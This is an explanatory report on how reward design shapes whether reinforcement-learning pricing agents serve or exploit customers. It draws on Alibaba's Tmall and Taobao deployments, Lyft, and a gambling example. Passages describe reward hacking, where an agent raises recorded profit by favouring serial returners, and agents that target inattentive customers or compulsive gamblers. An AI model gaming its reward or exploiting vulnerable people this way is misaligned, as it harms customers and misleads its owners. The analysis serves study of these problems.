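# Reinforcement-learning pricing agents: how the reward shapes whether they exploit or serve customers

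## How a pricing agent learns and what counts as exploitation

Algorithmic pricing is the use of software to set prices. Airlines, hotels and railways adopted it long ago to sell seats and rooms, and online shops, ride-hailing platforms and landlords have followed. Spann, Bertini and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing*, describe the usual division of labour: managers choose an objective and some constraints, and the software picks the prices. Of the 71 pricing managers whose survey answers they analysed, about two thirds worked for a company that prices at least some of its products this way. (About half of those companies still change prices only once a quarter or less.)

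A pricing agent is software that sets prices and adjusts them based on the results. One way to build it is with reinforcement learning. The agent tries a price, receives a number called the reward, and over time shifts towards prices that bring higher rewards. The seller decides what the reward measures, which is usually profit. How customers fare then depends on which ways of raising profit are available to the agent, such as filling empty seats or overcharging people who no longer read their bills.

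### One shop and one agent

Suppose a shop sells a single product and lets an agent set the price each week. Each Monday the agent observes whether the coming week looks normal or quiet. That observation is the *state*, the price is the *action*, and the week's profit is the *reward*. The *policy* is the rule that maps each state to a price, for instance 60 in a normal week and 40 in a quiet one. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one period later counts today. At γ = 0.9, a profit of 1,000 next week counts as 900 now.

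Q-learning, a method that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989 and that Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, sets out alongside its descendants, keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and price. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted profit that follows if the agent charges price a in state s and prices as well as possible afterwards. After each week the agent corrects one entry:

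Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the profit just earned and s′ is the next state. max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry for that state across all prices a′. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate.

Say the table holds 12,000 for charging 60 in a normal week. The agent charges 60, 40 people buy, and the shop earns 1,600. The next week is quiet, and the best entry for a quiet week is 9,000. With γ = 0.9 the new estimate is 1,600 + 0.9 × 9,000 = 9,700, which is 2,300 below the old one. With α = 0.1 the entry drops by a tenth of that gap, to 11,770. The entry drops because a poor week followed, even though no other price would have earned more in the week the agent charged 60.

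If high prices drive visitors away, quiet weeks will tend to follow high prices, the entries for high prices will fall, and the agent will learn to charge less. If γ is 0, only the current week counts, so the agent will not learn to charge less for this reason. An agent with a high γ may therefore treat customers better than one with a low γ, but only to the extent that harming them reduces the seller's later profit.

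The agent usually picks the price with the highest entry, but occasionally tries another at random. Textbooks call picking the highest entry "exploitation", but "greedy choice" is clearer here because "exploitation" can also mean taking advantage of customers. The random trials cost money when the customers are real. Rawat cites a result by Kleinberg and Leighton for a seller who starts with no knowledge of demand: in the worst case, even the best algorithm loses revenue that grows with the square root of the number of customers. After 10,000 customers, the loss is roughly 100 customers' worth of revenue. It is this high because the seller learns only whether each person bought, not what that person would have paid.

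### What the seller earns and what buyers keep

In a normal week, let 100 − p people buy at price p, and let each unit cost the shop 20. The *margin* is p − 20, and profit is the margin times the number of buyers:

(p − 20)(100 − p) = −p² + 120p − 2,000

The slope of this curve is 120 − 2p, which reaches zero at p = 60. At that price 40 people buy, the margin is 40 and profit is 1,600.

*Regulating Online Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) describes *consumer surplus* as the additional benefit buyers get from paying less than they were willing to. It is the most each buyer would have paid minus what they did pay, summed over all buyers. At a price of 60, the buyer who values the product most, at 100, gains 40, while the buyer who values it least breaks even. The forty buyers gain 20 each on average, or 800 in total.

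| Price | Buyers | Profit | Consumer surplus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 0 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| 40 | 60 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 3,000 |
| 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 | 2,400 |
| 80 | 20 | 1,200 | 200 | 1,400 |

Profit is the same in the rows for 40 and 80, but buyer surplus is nine times as large at 40. An agent whose reward is profit has no incentive to choose one over the other. It also couldn't easily learn which is better for buyers, because surplus depends on their willingness to pay, which sales records don't contain.

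Sellers can measure *engagement*, meaning customer activity such as visits, repeat purchases or renewals. Engagement is often a poor stand-in for customers' surplus, although it would be a decent one in the table, where the number of buyers rises and falls with their surplus. For example, an automatic renewal counts the same whether the customer compared five offers or forgot that the contract existed.

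### Serving buyers and exploiting them

Some ways of raising profit also benefit buyers. Suppose that in a quiet week only 60 − p people buy at price p. A shop that keeps its price at 60 sells nothing, while an agent that cuts the price to 40 sells 20 units, makes a profit of 400, and gives buyers a surplus of 200. If the shop has already paid for stock that will spoil by Sunday, the unit cost of 20 no longer affects the pricing decision, so the best price in a normal week falls from 60 to 50. Revenue then rises from 2,400 to 2,500 and consumer surplus from 800 to 1,250. The agent can also offer a student rate of 40. If it goes only to people who would never pay 60, the shop sells 20 more units, which adds 400 to profit and 200 to surplus, and nobody else pays more.

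Field evidence shows that automated pricing doesn't always raise prices. Spann and colleagues review a study of Airbnb hosts who adopted the platform's pricing tool. On average, their revenue rose by 8.6 percent while their prices fell by 5.7 percent. They also describe a restaurant delivery company that replaced its flat fee with one set by an algorithm every ten minutes, after which the average fee was lower. A lower average doesn't prove that every customer gained, since people who order at the busiest hour may pay more.

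Other ways of raising profit take money from buyers. If several sellers competed, each with a unit cost of 20, the price in the example would fall towards 20 and buyers would keep up to 3,200. A shop that gets rid of its rivals, or whose software learns not to undercut them, can raise its price to 60. Profit then rises by 1,600 and buyers lose 2,400. A shop with enough personal data to charge each person exactly what the product is worth to them would earn the whole 3,200 and leave buyers with nothing.

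Deception is the most instructive case because it makes the usual measure of consumer surplus unreliable. Suppose misleading claims make everyone overrate the product by 20. Then 120 − p people buy at price p, the most profitable price is 70, and profit rises from 1,600 to 2,500. Consumer surplus computed from what people are willing to pay rises from 800 to 1,250, but true surplus falls to 250. The product is actually worth between 50 and 100 to the 50 buyers, or 75 on average, and they each paid 70, so 20 of them paid more than it is worth to them.

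In this report, *exploitation* means profiting from a customer's lack of alternatives, information, attention or self-control without giving added value in return. A pharmacy that opens at night profits from people who have few alternatives, but this isn't exploitation, because being open at night is added value. The legal scholar Oren Bar-Gill draws a similar line in Harvard Magazine's *Controlling AI Influence Over Consumers* (2024). Bar-Gill accepts prices that vary with how much people value a product and can afford to pay, since this lets more people buy, but sees much more harm when one customer pays more than another only because of a stronger cognitive bias.

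So no pricing technique is exploitative in itself. In *Algorithmic Harm* (2025), Bar-Gill and Sunstein expect algorithms to help consumers who are well informed and free of behavioural biases, and to harm those who are not. In a reply to critics of the book, Sunstein and Bar-Gill (2026) attribute both the benefits and the harms largely to personalisation.

### A full train and a discount for leavers

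One reason for a railway to charge more for the last seats on a busy train is that a seat sold now can't be sold later, though the higher fare can look like exploitation of late travellers, who have few alternatives. Dupuis, Ivaldi and Pouyet (2015), in *A Welfare Assessment of Revenue Management Systems*, modelled this with an equation close in form to the Q-learning update, in which the state is the number of seats left and the time remaining. If a seat sells, the operator gets the fare plus the expected value of the remaining seats. Otherwise, it keeps the expected value of all of them. The fare rises when seats run short relative to time, because holding one back becomes more valuable, and falls when time runs short. They solved the model by computation, with no learning agent. Compared with the best fixed fare, varying the fare raised consumer surplus across a wide range of settings,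 mainly because more seats sold. They assumed that travellers buy at once or give up, so the model leaves out any losses from waiting for a discount that never comes.

Data from real trains give more qualified support. *Instrument-Free Demand Estimation Using Relative Prices Variation* (D'Haultfœuille, Wang and colleagues, 2022) estimated demand from the ticket sales of iDTGV, a subsidiary of the French state railway, and computed what other fare policies would have done. If the operator doesn't know in advance how popular a given train will be, the best variable fares leave travellers with about 19 percent more surplus than the best fixed fare. If it does know, the difference shrinks to about 2 percent. Nearly all of the gain therefore comes from learning about demand as bookings arrive, which is what a learning agent is designed to do. The fares iDTGV actually charged left travellers about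 as well off as a good fixed fare would have.

The main estimates assume that a 1 percent rise in the fare always cuts demand by about 4.04 percent. Under that assumption, consumer surplus equals revenue divided by 3.04 at every fare, so anything that raises revenue must raise surplus in the same proportion. The calculation therefore could not have identified a fare policy that enriched the railway at the expense of its passengers as a group.

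An average can also hide losses to some customers. *The Welfare Effects of Dynamic Pricing*, an analysis of airline markets, estimates that changing fares over time raises overall welfare, but benefits leisure travellers who book early and harms business travellers who book late. Late bookers do get seats that would otherwise have been sold already. In that model, fares rise because of unexpected demand and because later customers care less about price, and whether welfare rises or falls in a given market depends on which reason dominates.

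That suggests a test for the train. If the fare would be lower on an empty train, the railway is charging for scarcity, and someone else wanted the seat. If the fare stays high on a half-empty train because the software has inferred that this passenger must travel today, the passenger is paying for a lack of alternatives and gets nothing extra. In simulations by Dupuis and colleagues, two operators that chose their capacity and then competed earned only slightly less than a monopolist, while consumer surplus doubled. So a monopoly railway's fares probably include both a charge for scarcity and a charge for the lack of alternatives.

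A discount that goes only to customers who are about to leave seems, by contrast, generous. Suppose a shop has 40 subscribers paying 60, and ten of them now value the product at only 55 and will cancel. The agent offers those ten a price of 50, and they stay. Each is 5 better off than if they had left, the other thirty still pay 60, and profit is 300 higher than if the ten had cancelled.

Suppose instead that all forty customers would stay at 60, but ten check the price and will cancel if it rises, while thirty never look. The agent raises the list price to 70 and offers the ten a "discount" back to 60. Profit again rises by 300, but this time all of it comes from the thirty who weren't paying attention, and the ten gain nothing from their discount. In both versions, the agent offers 10 off to customers who are likely to leave and collects the same extra reward. Whether it exploits anyone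 depends on what happened to the price for everybody else, so a regulator or researcher who looked only at the discount would learn very little.

### Reward hacking and rewards that leave the customer out

When software with a learned policy behaves badly, people often suspect *reward hacking*, in which an agent scores well in a way its designer did not intend. A pricing agent could do this if the shop's sales feed credited each order on the day it was placed but booked refunds in another account. The agent could learn to give its best discounts to people who order five sizes and return four. Recorded profit would rise while real profit fell, harming the shopkeeper.

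In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. They prove that, across all possible policies, including those that randomise, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant. Some policy can therefore exploit almost any gap between what the seller measures and what the seller wants, though a given agent may never find it.

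The mathematics doesn't specify whose reward is the true one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) takes it to be what the developers actually want, which is the ordinary meaning. By that standard, an agent that moves the price from 40 to 60 in the example has not hacked its reward, because its owner wanted profit and profit rose from 1,200 to 1,600. If the true reward were instead profit plus consumer surplus, a total that fell from 3,000 to 2,400, the same agent would count as a hacker. But that stretches the term too far, since it would also cover a shopkeeper who worked out the same price by hand.

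It seems better to say that the agent correctly maximises an *incomplete* reward. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) distinguish this problem, where the designer has left out something that matters, from reward hacking, where optimisation finds a loophole in the reward. They model a world with several valuable attributes, a reward that covers only some of them, and limited resources that force trade-offs among them all. They prove that if the optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its lowest possible value, because the agent could trade any that remained for a little more of something the reward counts.

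In the shop, though, consumer surplus is still 800 at the profit-maximising price, because the shop charges everyone the same price and can't take more from buyers without losing sales that are worth more. This rules out the theorem's trade-off. Personal data makes that trade-off possible, and in the limit the seller gets 3,200 and the buyers get nothing, as in the theorem. Inattentive customers also make it possible, since a seller can raise their price without losing them. An agent can therefore become more exploitative with no change to its reward if someone gives it more data or more kinds of offer to choose from.

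Much exploitative pricing involves this kind of incomplete reward because leaving out customers' interests is usually deliberate, or at least ordinary business. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) defines algorithmic pricing as the use of software to set prices that maximise the seller's profits. The reward in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing* (2026) is typical. Each simulated seller receives its revenue minus its cost, so buyers affect the reward only through demand. The overall objective averages the discounted total of these rewards across sellers.

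The diagnosis matters because the remedies differ. Measuring profit properly fixes the refund problem, but it doesn't help the thirty inattentive subscribers and may make things worse for them. Helping them requires changing the objective, for example by giving their surplus some weight, or limiting what the agent may do. Managers already impose limits when they themselves dislike a result. Spann and colleagues describe a chain of gift shops in zoos and aquariums whose managers cap the price gap between similar products, so that a plush raccoon can't cost $10 while a plush penguin costs $90, even if the algorithm calculates that those prices are optimal.

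Customers have no such access to the settings. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions with contracts, which also never cover everything. It lists two ways economists expect the gaps to be filled: the parties renegotiate later, or an outside adjudicator with better information completes the terms. A seller can do the equivalent of renegotiating by changing its software's reward whenever it likes. Customers were never a party to the reward, so they have only the outside adjudicator to rely on.

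## Choosing the reward: Alibaba's pricing experiment on Tmall

In July 2018 the Chinese company Alibaba began letting reinforcement-learning agents set real prices on Tmall, its marketplace for brands and retailers. The trials lasted months and covered thousands of products. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) built the agents and described them in *Dynamic Pricing on E-commerce Platform with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They knew of no earlier field experiment in pricing that used *deep* reinforcement learning, in which a neural network replaces the table of values. They considered several rewards and judged them by whether an agent could learn from them and how much the products then earned. They didn't compare the rewards' effects on customers, which differ more than one might expect.

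### What the agents observed and could charge

The agents priced each product separately, once a day. The state had four groups of features:

- prices, including discounts and coupons
- sales volume and revenue
- traffic, meaning page views, distinct visitors and buyers
- competition, meaning customer comments and the state of similar products

After talking to Alibaba's pricing managers, Liu and colleagues decided to change prices once a day. A shorter interval leaves little time to observe a price's effect, and rapid changes can damage a product's reputation with shoppers.

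The agent could set prices only between the lowest and highest at which a product had sold over some past period. Liu and colleagues tried two methods for choosing a price in that range. The first, a deep Q-network, divides the range into equal bands and estimates a value for each. If a product has sold for between 40 and 60, ten bands are each 2 wide and a hundred are each 0.20 wide. Wide bands make the agent imprecise, but narrow ones leave it with many prices that nobody has tried. A hundred bands did best in a test of five settings from 10 to 200. The second method, deep deterministic policy gradient, outputs an exact price. One network proposes the price, another estimates its long-run value, and training shifts the proposals toward prices with higher estimates.

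### Learning from the managers' past prices

An untrained agent prices badly, which would have cost money on Tmall. Robots and game-playing programs can make their early mistakes in a simulator, but no accurate simulator of Tmall's shoppers existed. Liu and colleagues therefore pre-trained the agents on past decisions made by pricing specialists and simple rules. Each record held the state, the price, the reward that followed and the next state, which is all the data required for a Q-learning update.

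They then trained the agents on 59 days of records from more than 40,000 everyday products and tested them offline on records from the 60th. A recorded reward counted only if the recorded price was close to the one the agent would have chosen. The test therefore couldn't evaluate prices the managers never tried, and because it covered only one day, it couldn't measure any later effect of a price.

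An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from past prices. Suppose the managers of the shop in the previous section charge 60 in normal weeks and sell 40 units, then cut the price to 40 in quiet weeks and sell 20. In the pooled records, a higher price appears to double sales, but a price of 40 would actually sell 60 units in a normal week. *Learning Deployable Causal Action Geometry under Temporal Non-Stationarity* (2026), written partly by Alibaba staff, proves that pooling records while demand drifts can reverse the ranking of two prices in this way. An agent that observes whether the week is quiet can avoid this mistake, which is a good reason to include traffic in the state, but it still can't correct for anything the managers knew that isn't in the records.

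### From revenue to the change in revenue per visitor

The obvious reward is revenue. On Tmall, though, the number of visitors to a product swings widely for reasons unrelated to its price. If a festival triples the shop's visitors from 100 to 300, revenue at a price of 60 triples from 2,400 to 7,200, and an agent rewarded with revenue will credit the price. Liu and colleagues therefore divided by the number of distinct visitors:

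r_t = revenue_t / visitors_t

This gives 24 with or without the festival. In data on 1,400 jewellery products and 4,800 kinds of candy, revenue per visitor also formed a more concave curve than revenue when plotted against price. The curve was closer to a single hump, with a best price for the agent to find.

Where they knew what the stock had cost, they could use profit instead:

r_t = profit_t / visitors_t

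The choice between the two affects buyers. An agent rewarded with revenue ignores the unit cost, so in the shop it would charge 50 instead of 60, the same price it would charge for stock about to spoil. Buyers gain, and the shop's profit falls from 1,600 to 1,500.

Rewarding the agent for revenue per visitor can work against buyers. Suppose 100 people visit a shop and 40 of them buy at a price of 60. Cutting the price to 50 attracts 50 more visitors, most of them just browsing, and 55 people buy. Revenue rises from 2,400 to 2,750, but revenue per visitor falls from 24 to about 18. The agent would learn to go back to 60, although both the shop and its customers did better at 50.

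Revenue per visitor suited luxuries but not fast-moving consumer goods, the everyday products that sell in large volumes. Over 90 days, the correlation between price level and revenue per visitor was −0.57 for 2,000 luxury products, so revenue per visitor tended to rise when prices fell. For 4,000 fast-moving goods the correlation was 0.15, and revenue per visitor fluctuated with little regard to price. An agent rewarded with it might never settle on a policy. Liu and colleagues therefore rewarded the change since τ days earlier:

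r_t = revenue_t / visitors_t − revenue_{t−τ} / visitors_{t−τ}

This looks like a new goal, but over a long run it is the same one. Write x_t for revenue per visitor on day t, and compare each day with the day before. If the days go on indefinitely, the discounted total of the changes is

(1 − γ)(x₁ + γx₂ + γ²x₃ + …) − x₀

Here x₀ is yesterday's figure, which no future price can alter. So whichever policy maximises the discounted total of revenue per visitor also maximises the discounted total of the changes. In the offline test the new reward gave better and steadier results, but in principle it was no kinder or harsher to buyers. (In a short season with a fixed end it would be a different goal, because rises and falls cancel out and nearly everything depends on the last day.)

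### Two live tests

Liu and colleagues couldn't run an ordinary A/B test because they considered it illegal to show customers different prices at the same time. Instead, they compared products priced by the agents with products priced by managers, matched by brand, category and sales pattern. To check the matching, they followed two matched groups under the same pricing policy for 30 days. The groups scored 1.00 and 0.99 on the index the researchers later used for everyday goods.

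| Test | Agents' products | Managers' products | Measure | Agents | Managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxury sale, 15 days | 500 | 2,000 | Revenue per visitor | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Luxury sale, 15 days | 500 | 2,000 | Profit per visitor | 0.16 | −0.04 |
| Everyday goods, first 30 days | 1,000 | 3,000 | Growth index, price bands | 5.10 | 1.00 |
| Everyday goods, next 30 days | part of the 1,000 | 3,000 | Growth index, price bands | 5.03 | 1.00 |
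| Everyday goods, next 30 days | rest of the 1,000 | 3,000 | Growth index, exact prices | 6.07 | 1.00 |

The luxury products were mainly handbags and clothes, with about ten items of each in stock. The agent chose among nine discounts, from 10 to 90 percent, and its reward was profit per visitor. In the fifteen days before the sale, the two groups did equally well at their everyday prices. During the sale the agent's products earned more on both measures.

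The luxury figures are relative to the managers' first day of the sale, which counts as 1 for revenue and −1 for profit. If the managers' average profit of −0.04 weights the fifteen days equally, their total was −0.6, so they made a small profit on average over the other fourteen days. They seem to have opened the sale below cost and then earned back part of the loss. A manager who wants to clear old stock might do that on purpose, so some of the gap may reflect different goals rather than better pricing.

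The agent also sold at a loss on day 26 of the test, with four days of the sale left. Revenue and profit per visitor then rose for the rest of the sale. The discount factor was 0.99, so those four days had a combined weight of about 3.9. A loss of 1 per visitor would be recovered if profit per visitor were then higher by more than about 0.26 on each of those days. An agent with a discount factor of 0 would have had no reason to accept the loss.

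Today's price can affect later sales, for instance when a burst of sales brings new reviews. *AIGP* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a later Alibaba system, adds that search and recommendation systems carry the effect of a price over several days. Still, day 26 was one day in one sale, and sales might have picked up anyway. Customers who bought that day got a bargain, but under the agent's reward the low price was worthwhile only because of what later customers would pay.

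The results for everyday goods need more careful reading because the index here measures the change in revenue per visitor from a year earlier, scaled so that the managers' products score 1. A score of 5 means five times the managers' change, not five times their revenue. For example, if revenue per visitor on the managers' products grew from 1.00 to 1.02, a score of 5 would mean growth from 1.00 to 1.10, or about 8 percent more revenue per visitor than the managers got.

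The managers were also easy to beat. They had so many products that they usually set a price at the start of the month and changed it only if revenue was disappointing, so the test mostly compared daily pricing with nearly fixed prices. The matching probably exaggerated the agents' advantage too, because products of the same brand and category are close substitutes. If shoppers switch from a manager's shampoo to one that the agent has just discounted, the agent's group gains and the comparison group loses. Alibaba as a whole may have gained much less than the difference between the groups.

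### What the customers got

None of these measures is consumer surplus, and neither revenue per visitor nor profit can substitute for it. In the shop, revenue per visitor rises from 24 to 25 whether the agent cuts the price from 60 to 50 or raises it from 40 to 50, but only the cut helps buyers. Average prices or the share of visitors who bought would help distinguish a cut from a rise, but Liu and colleagues reported the live results only as revenue per visitor, profit per visitor and the growth index.

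Some luxury buyers probably did worse under the agent because they missed out on the managers' opening prices, but those prices were below cost, and declining to sell a handbag at a loss isn't exploitation.

The upper price limit protected buyers more than anything in the reward did. Liu and colleagues worried mainly about the capital a bad price could cost Alibaba, but the limit also stopped the agent from charging more for an everyday product than the highest price it had already sold for. This prevented only the worst outcomes. If a product used to reach its highest price once a month, the agent could charge that price every day, and buyers would pay more on average.

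Limits of this kind may also tighten over time. If the window of past prices moves forward, the agent's own prices gradually fill it. The agent never prices above the ceiling, so the ceiling can't rise, but the floor can rise once the low prices drop out of the window, and the agent can then no longer go back to them.

Everyone saw the same price at the same time, which the authors believed the law required. This also protected buyers, because the agent couldn't charge more to the people who would pay most.

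### Deployed pricing since then

*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) notes that several companies publicise their use of reinforcement learning to set prices, and gives Alibaba as an example. Detailed results are scarcer. In March 2026 Rawat described at length two pricing systems used in the field, Tmall's and one piloted in 2015 at five Shanghai hotels of the China Lodging Group. In the hotel pilot, the agent chose an average discount of 10, 20 or 30 percent, and a conventional optimiser divided the rooms among booking channels. Revenue per available room rose by 11.8 percent against a comparison built from other hotels in the city, and the chain adopted the system.

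The pilot's effect on guests is as hard to interpret as the effect of Tmall's on shoppers. Room rates rose by about 6 percent and occupancy by about 5 percent, but neither change was statistically significant. Companies may also deploy only part of a design. Rawat describes a Taobao recommendation system whose action included something like a price, but only its ranking score had any effect in live use.

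Alibaba has since run larger tests that randomise products instead of customers. *Learning Deployable Causal Action Geometry under Temporal Non-Stationarity* reports one that used no reinforcement learning. The system estimates how demand responds to today's price and ignores later effects. It raised the value of sales by 1.16 percent and the number of purchases by 1.70 percent on about 280,000 Taobao items over 26 days in spring 2026. The average purchase was therefore about half a percent cheaper, which could mean that buyers paid slightly lower prices or that they bought more of the cheaper items.

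The system that Ma and colleagues describe sets daily discounts for about 200,000 products on Tao Factory, a section of Taobao where the platform controls prices. A large language model reads sales data, product descriptions and reviews, then chooses how much to change the discount. Reinforcement learning comes in during training, when a value estimator built from six months of records ranks possible discounts and the language model learns to prefer the higher-ranked ones. The estimator's reward is

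r_t = 0.8 (progress_t − reference progress) + 0.2 [log(1 + ROI_t) − log(1 + reference ROI)]

Progress is the day's contribution to a 14-day sales target, and ROI is return on investment. The reference values are averages for successful products in the same category. Subtracting them keeps the agent from being rewarded for a product's popularity, which was also the problem with using revenue as the reward on Tmall.

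A reward weighted towards sales growth encourages the agent to cut prices on new products, which benefits early buyers. But the discount factor is 0.95, so a reward 60 days away counts for less than 5 percent of its value, and the prices customers pay once a product is established have little effect on today's decision.

Over 14 days, the system raised the value of sales by 13.21 percent and return on investment by 7.59 percent, compared with a neural network that predicts how sales respond to price. Another reinforcement-learning agent, already in production, raised sales by 9.04 percent against the same baseline. Deep deterministic policy gradient, which won the Tmall test of everyday goods, had the lowest estimated long-term value of ten methods in an offline comparison.

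The new system doesn't use profiles of individual customers. It must keep the price between 50 and 100 percent of the list price and can't move it by more than 20 percentage points in a day. Ma and colleagues say the lower limit is needed to protect returns. The upper limit helps buyers only if the list price is realistic.

One of their examples is a children's desk. From its excellent reviews and the back-to-school season, the model predicted that buyers would pay more, and it set the price at 85 percent of list, where an older model had chosen 71. Ma and colleagues count this as a success because it preserved margin without slowing sales. The same desk costs parents about 20 percent more, though the price is still a discount and every parent gets it. But if the warehouse had plenty of desks, parents paid the seasonal part of the increase because they needed a desk by the start of term,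 not because desks were scarce.

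## Rewarding return visits: coupons on Taobao

Taobao Deals, a discount shopping app that Alibaba launched in 2020, gave each user a coupon the first time they opened it each day. The coupon was worth between 0.50 and 1.10 yuan, roughly 8 to 17 US cents, and expired after 24 hours. A coupon is a price cut for one person, so software that decides how much each user gets is a pricing agent, even if the listed prices never change. *BCORLE(λ)*, a paper by Zhang, Tang and colleagues for the 2021 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, describes an agent that set the value of each user's coupon. It was rewarded when users returned to the app, whereas the Tmall agents were rewarded for sales.

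### The price of a visit

The agent received a reward of 0 if the user returned the next day and −1 if they didn't. A brief visit to look at the coupon was enough, since purchases didn't affect the reward. The state included details such as the user's age, gender and location, as well as which coupons they had received and how often they returned the day after receiving each kind.

With that reward alone, the agent would give everyone whichever coupon made a return likeliest, usually the largest. But the budget was 4.10 yuan per user per week, so Zhang and colleagues subtracted the cost of the coupon:

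r_t − λ c_t

Here c_t is the coupon's value in yuan, and the budget multiplier λ is the number of missed days that one yuan is worth. In the live test λ was 0.55, so adding 0.10 yuan to a coupon was worthwhile only if it prevented at least 0.055 missed days, counting later days as well as the next one.

Nobody knows the right λ in advance, so earlier methods required guessing a value, training a policy, checking what it cost, and retraining with an adjusted value. Zhang and colleagues instead copied every training record many times, each copy with a different λ, and trained a single network that takes λ as an input. They then chose the λ whose estimated cost came within 0.10 yuan of the budget without exceeding it. In a simulation, this cut training time from 2.2 hours to 0.44 hours. A manager can also change the budget without retraining the agent.

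The agent learned from over 2 million existing check-in records from early 2021, because money spent on badly chosen coupons can't be recovered. But if users of some kind rarely received a 1.10 coupon, the network's estimate of its value for them is mostly guesswork, and an agent that picks the coupon with the highest estimate will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high by chance. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate the old policy and let the agent choose only coupons that the old policy gave reasonably often to similar users. They also averaged several value estimates. As a result, the agent could change which users got which existing coupons but couldn't try anything new on them.

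They tested the agent on 10,000 simulated users over 30 days before deploying it. A higher λ led to lower spending and fewer logins, as it should. But they had built the simulated users so that a larger coupon never made a return less likely, so the simulation checks the software but doesn't provide evidence about real shoppers.

### The same money for more visits

The new agent ran alongside the app's existing methods for two weeks in March. Those methods predicted how each user would respond to a coupon the next day and then divided the budget.

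| Week | Method | Days with a login, per user | Coupons per user (yuan) | Average coupon (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Existing (logistic regression) | 5.04 | 4.06 | 0.81 |
| 1 | New agent | 5.83 | 4.07 | 0.70 |
| 2 | Existing (logistic regression) | 5.31 | 4.07 | 0.77 |
| 2 | New agent | 5.99 | 4.05 | 0.68 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to planning beyond the next day. Two other reinforcement-learning methods also produced 9 to 14 percent more logins per yuan than both existing methods, which supports that explanation.

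The last column can be calculated from the others because each day's first login triggers exactly one coupon. The researchers' main measure of success was return on investment, defined as logins divided by coupon cost, which equals one divided by the average coupon value. It rose by 15 percent in the first week because the average coupon shrank by 13 percent. Users as a group received the same amount of money as before but made more visits to collect it.

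Customers may still have gained, if they found things they wanted on the extra visits. The test measured logins and coupon costs, so it doesn't show whether they did. The conference asks authors whether they have discussed potential negative effects on society, and Zhang and colleagues answered that they believed there were none. That answer is defensible for a coupon worth ten cents, but the method would work just as well for other products.

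### One coupon and two customers

Suppose the agent has one coupon, worth 0.50 yuan, and two customers. The loyal customer will come back tomorrow with probability 0.9, with or without the coupon. The wavering customer will come back with probability 0.3 without it and 0.6 with it. The expected number of visits is 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 if the loyal customer gets the coupon and 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 if the wavering one does. The agent therefore gives it to the wavering customer, whether the seller rewards all visits or only extra ones. At λ = 0.55, the coupon counts as much as 0.275 missed days and prevents an expected 0.3, so it is just worth giving. If both customers then buy a 10-yuan item, the loyal one pays 10 yuan and the wavering one pays 9.50.

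Researchers at the ride-hailing company Lyft reached much the same policy from real records. In *Next Best Action*, Ramachandiran, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted riders into eight stages by how recently and how often they had ridden and how much they had spent. From 52 weeks of data, they estimated how a coupon in each stage affects the rider's value that week and the stage the rider moves to next. A coupon nearly tripled the week's value for one group of lapsed high-value riders but added very little for the most loyal riders. Lyft's past policy had favoured loyal riders, and the new one moved some of their coupons to lapsed and new riders. That raised the estimated long-run value of a customer by 19 percent, though the researchers haven't yet tested the policy on live riders. The estimate also assumes that the records include everything that affected both who got a coupon and how much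 they rode.

*Personalized Promotions in Practice* (Baek, Ma and Mitrofanov, 2025) reports a live test on over 20 million customers of a US home-decor retailer. The system doesn't use reinforcement learning. Each day it predicts how likely each customer is to buy at each of five discounts, from 10 to 20 percent, and sends the one with the highest expected revenue that day, using a multiplier to control the budget. It raised revenue per customer by 4.5 percent over the retailer's older method, partly by sending small discounts to people who were going to buy anyway. Yet the largest discounts tended to go to the most engaged customers, those who open the most emails, because the model predicts that they will behave like bargain hunters. So loyal customers needn't pay more unless they behave as if the discount makes no difference.

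Baek and colleagues also found that customers who have recently seen a good discount respond less to the next one. If a customer remembers the best of the last three offers, the most profitable long-run policy can be to repeat a cycle of discounts such as 15, 15, 15, 12, 12, 12 and 20 percent. A customer who has to buy on a 12 percent day pays a tenth more for the same goods than one who can wait for the 20 percent discount.

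Whether the agent exploits the loyal customer depends partly on where the coupon money came from, but more on the reason for her 0.9. If the coupon is new money, she pays what she paid before and loses nothing. If both customers used to get 0.25 yuan each, she is now 0.25 yuan worse off, as some of Lyft's loyal riders would be. If she has compared the alternatives and likes this app best, she gets something for the higher price. If she has never looked at another app, the seller is profiting from her inattention, which is a mild form of exploitation. The agent's records show 0.9 in both cases.

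### Free bets and game purchases

Half a yuan hardly matters to most people. The same calculation is more dangerous where customers come back because they can't stop.

The wavering customer, whose chance of returning rises from 0.3 to 0.6, might be a shopper who finds the app a bit dull, or a gambler who is trying to quit, has stayed away for a week, and gives in when a free bet arrives. An agent rewarded for return visits has no incentive to distinguish them. The University of Bristol's *Study shows bombarding gamblers with offers greatly increases betting and gambling harm* quotes Naman Jawaid, a former gambling addict who remembers free bets arriving after a few days without betting. This is one person's recollection, but it fits what one would expect from a system that aims offers at lapsed customers.

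Adding revenue to the reward makes matters worse. Suppose a free bet costs the operator 10 and raises each of two gamblers' chance of returning by 0.3. The casual gambler loses 20 on an average return visit and the compulsive one loses 200. The free bet brings in an average of 6 from the casual gambler and 60 from the compulsive one, so it is worth sending only to the compulsive gambler.

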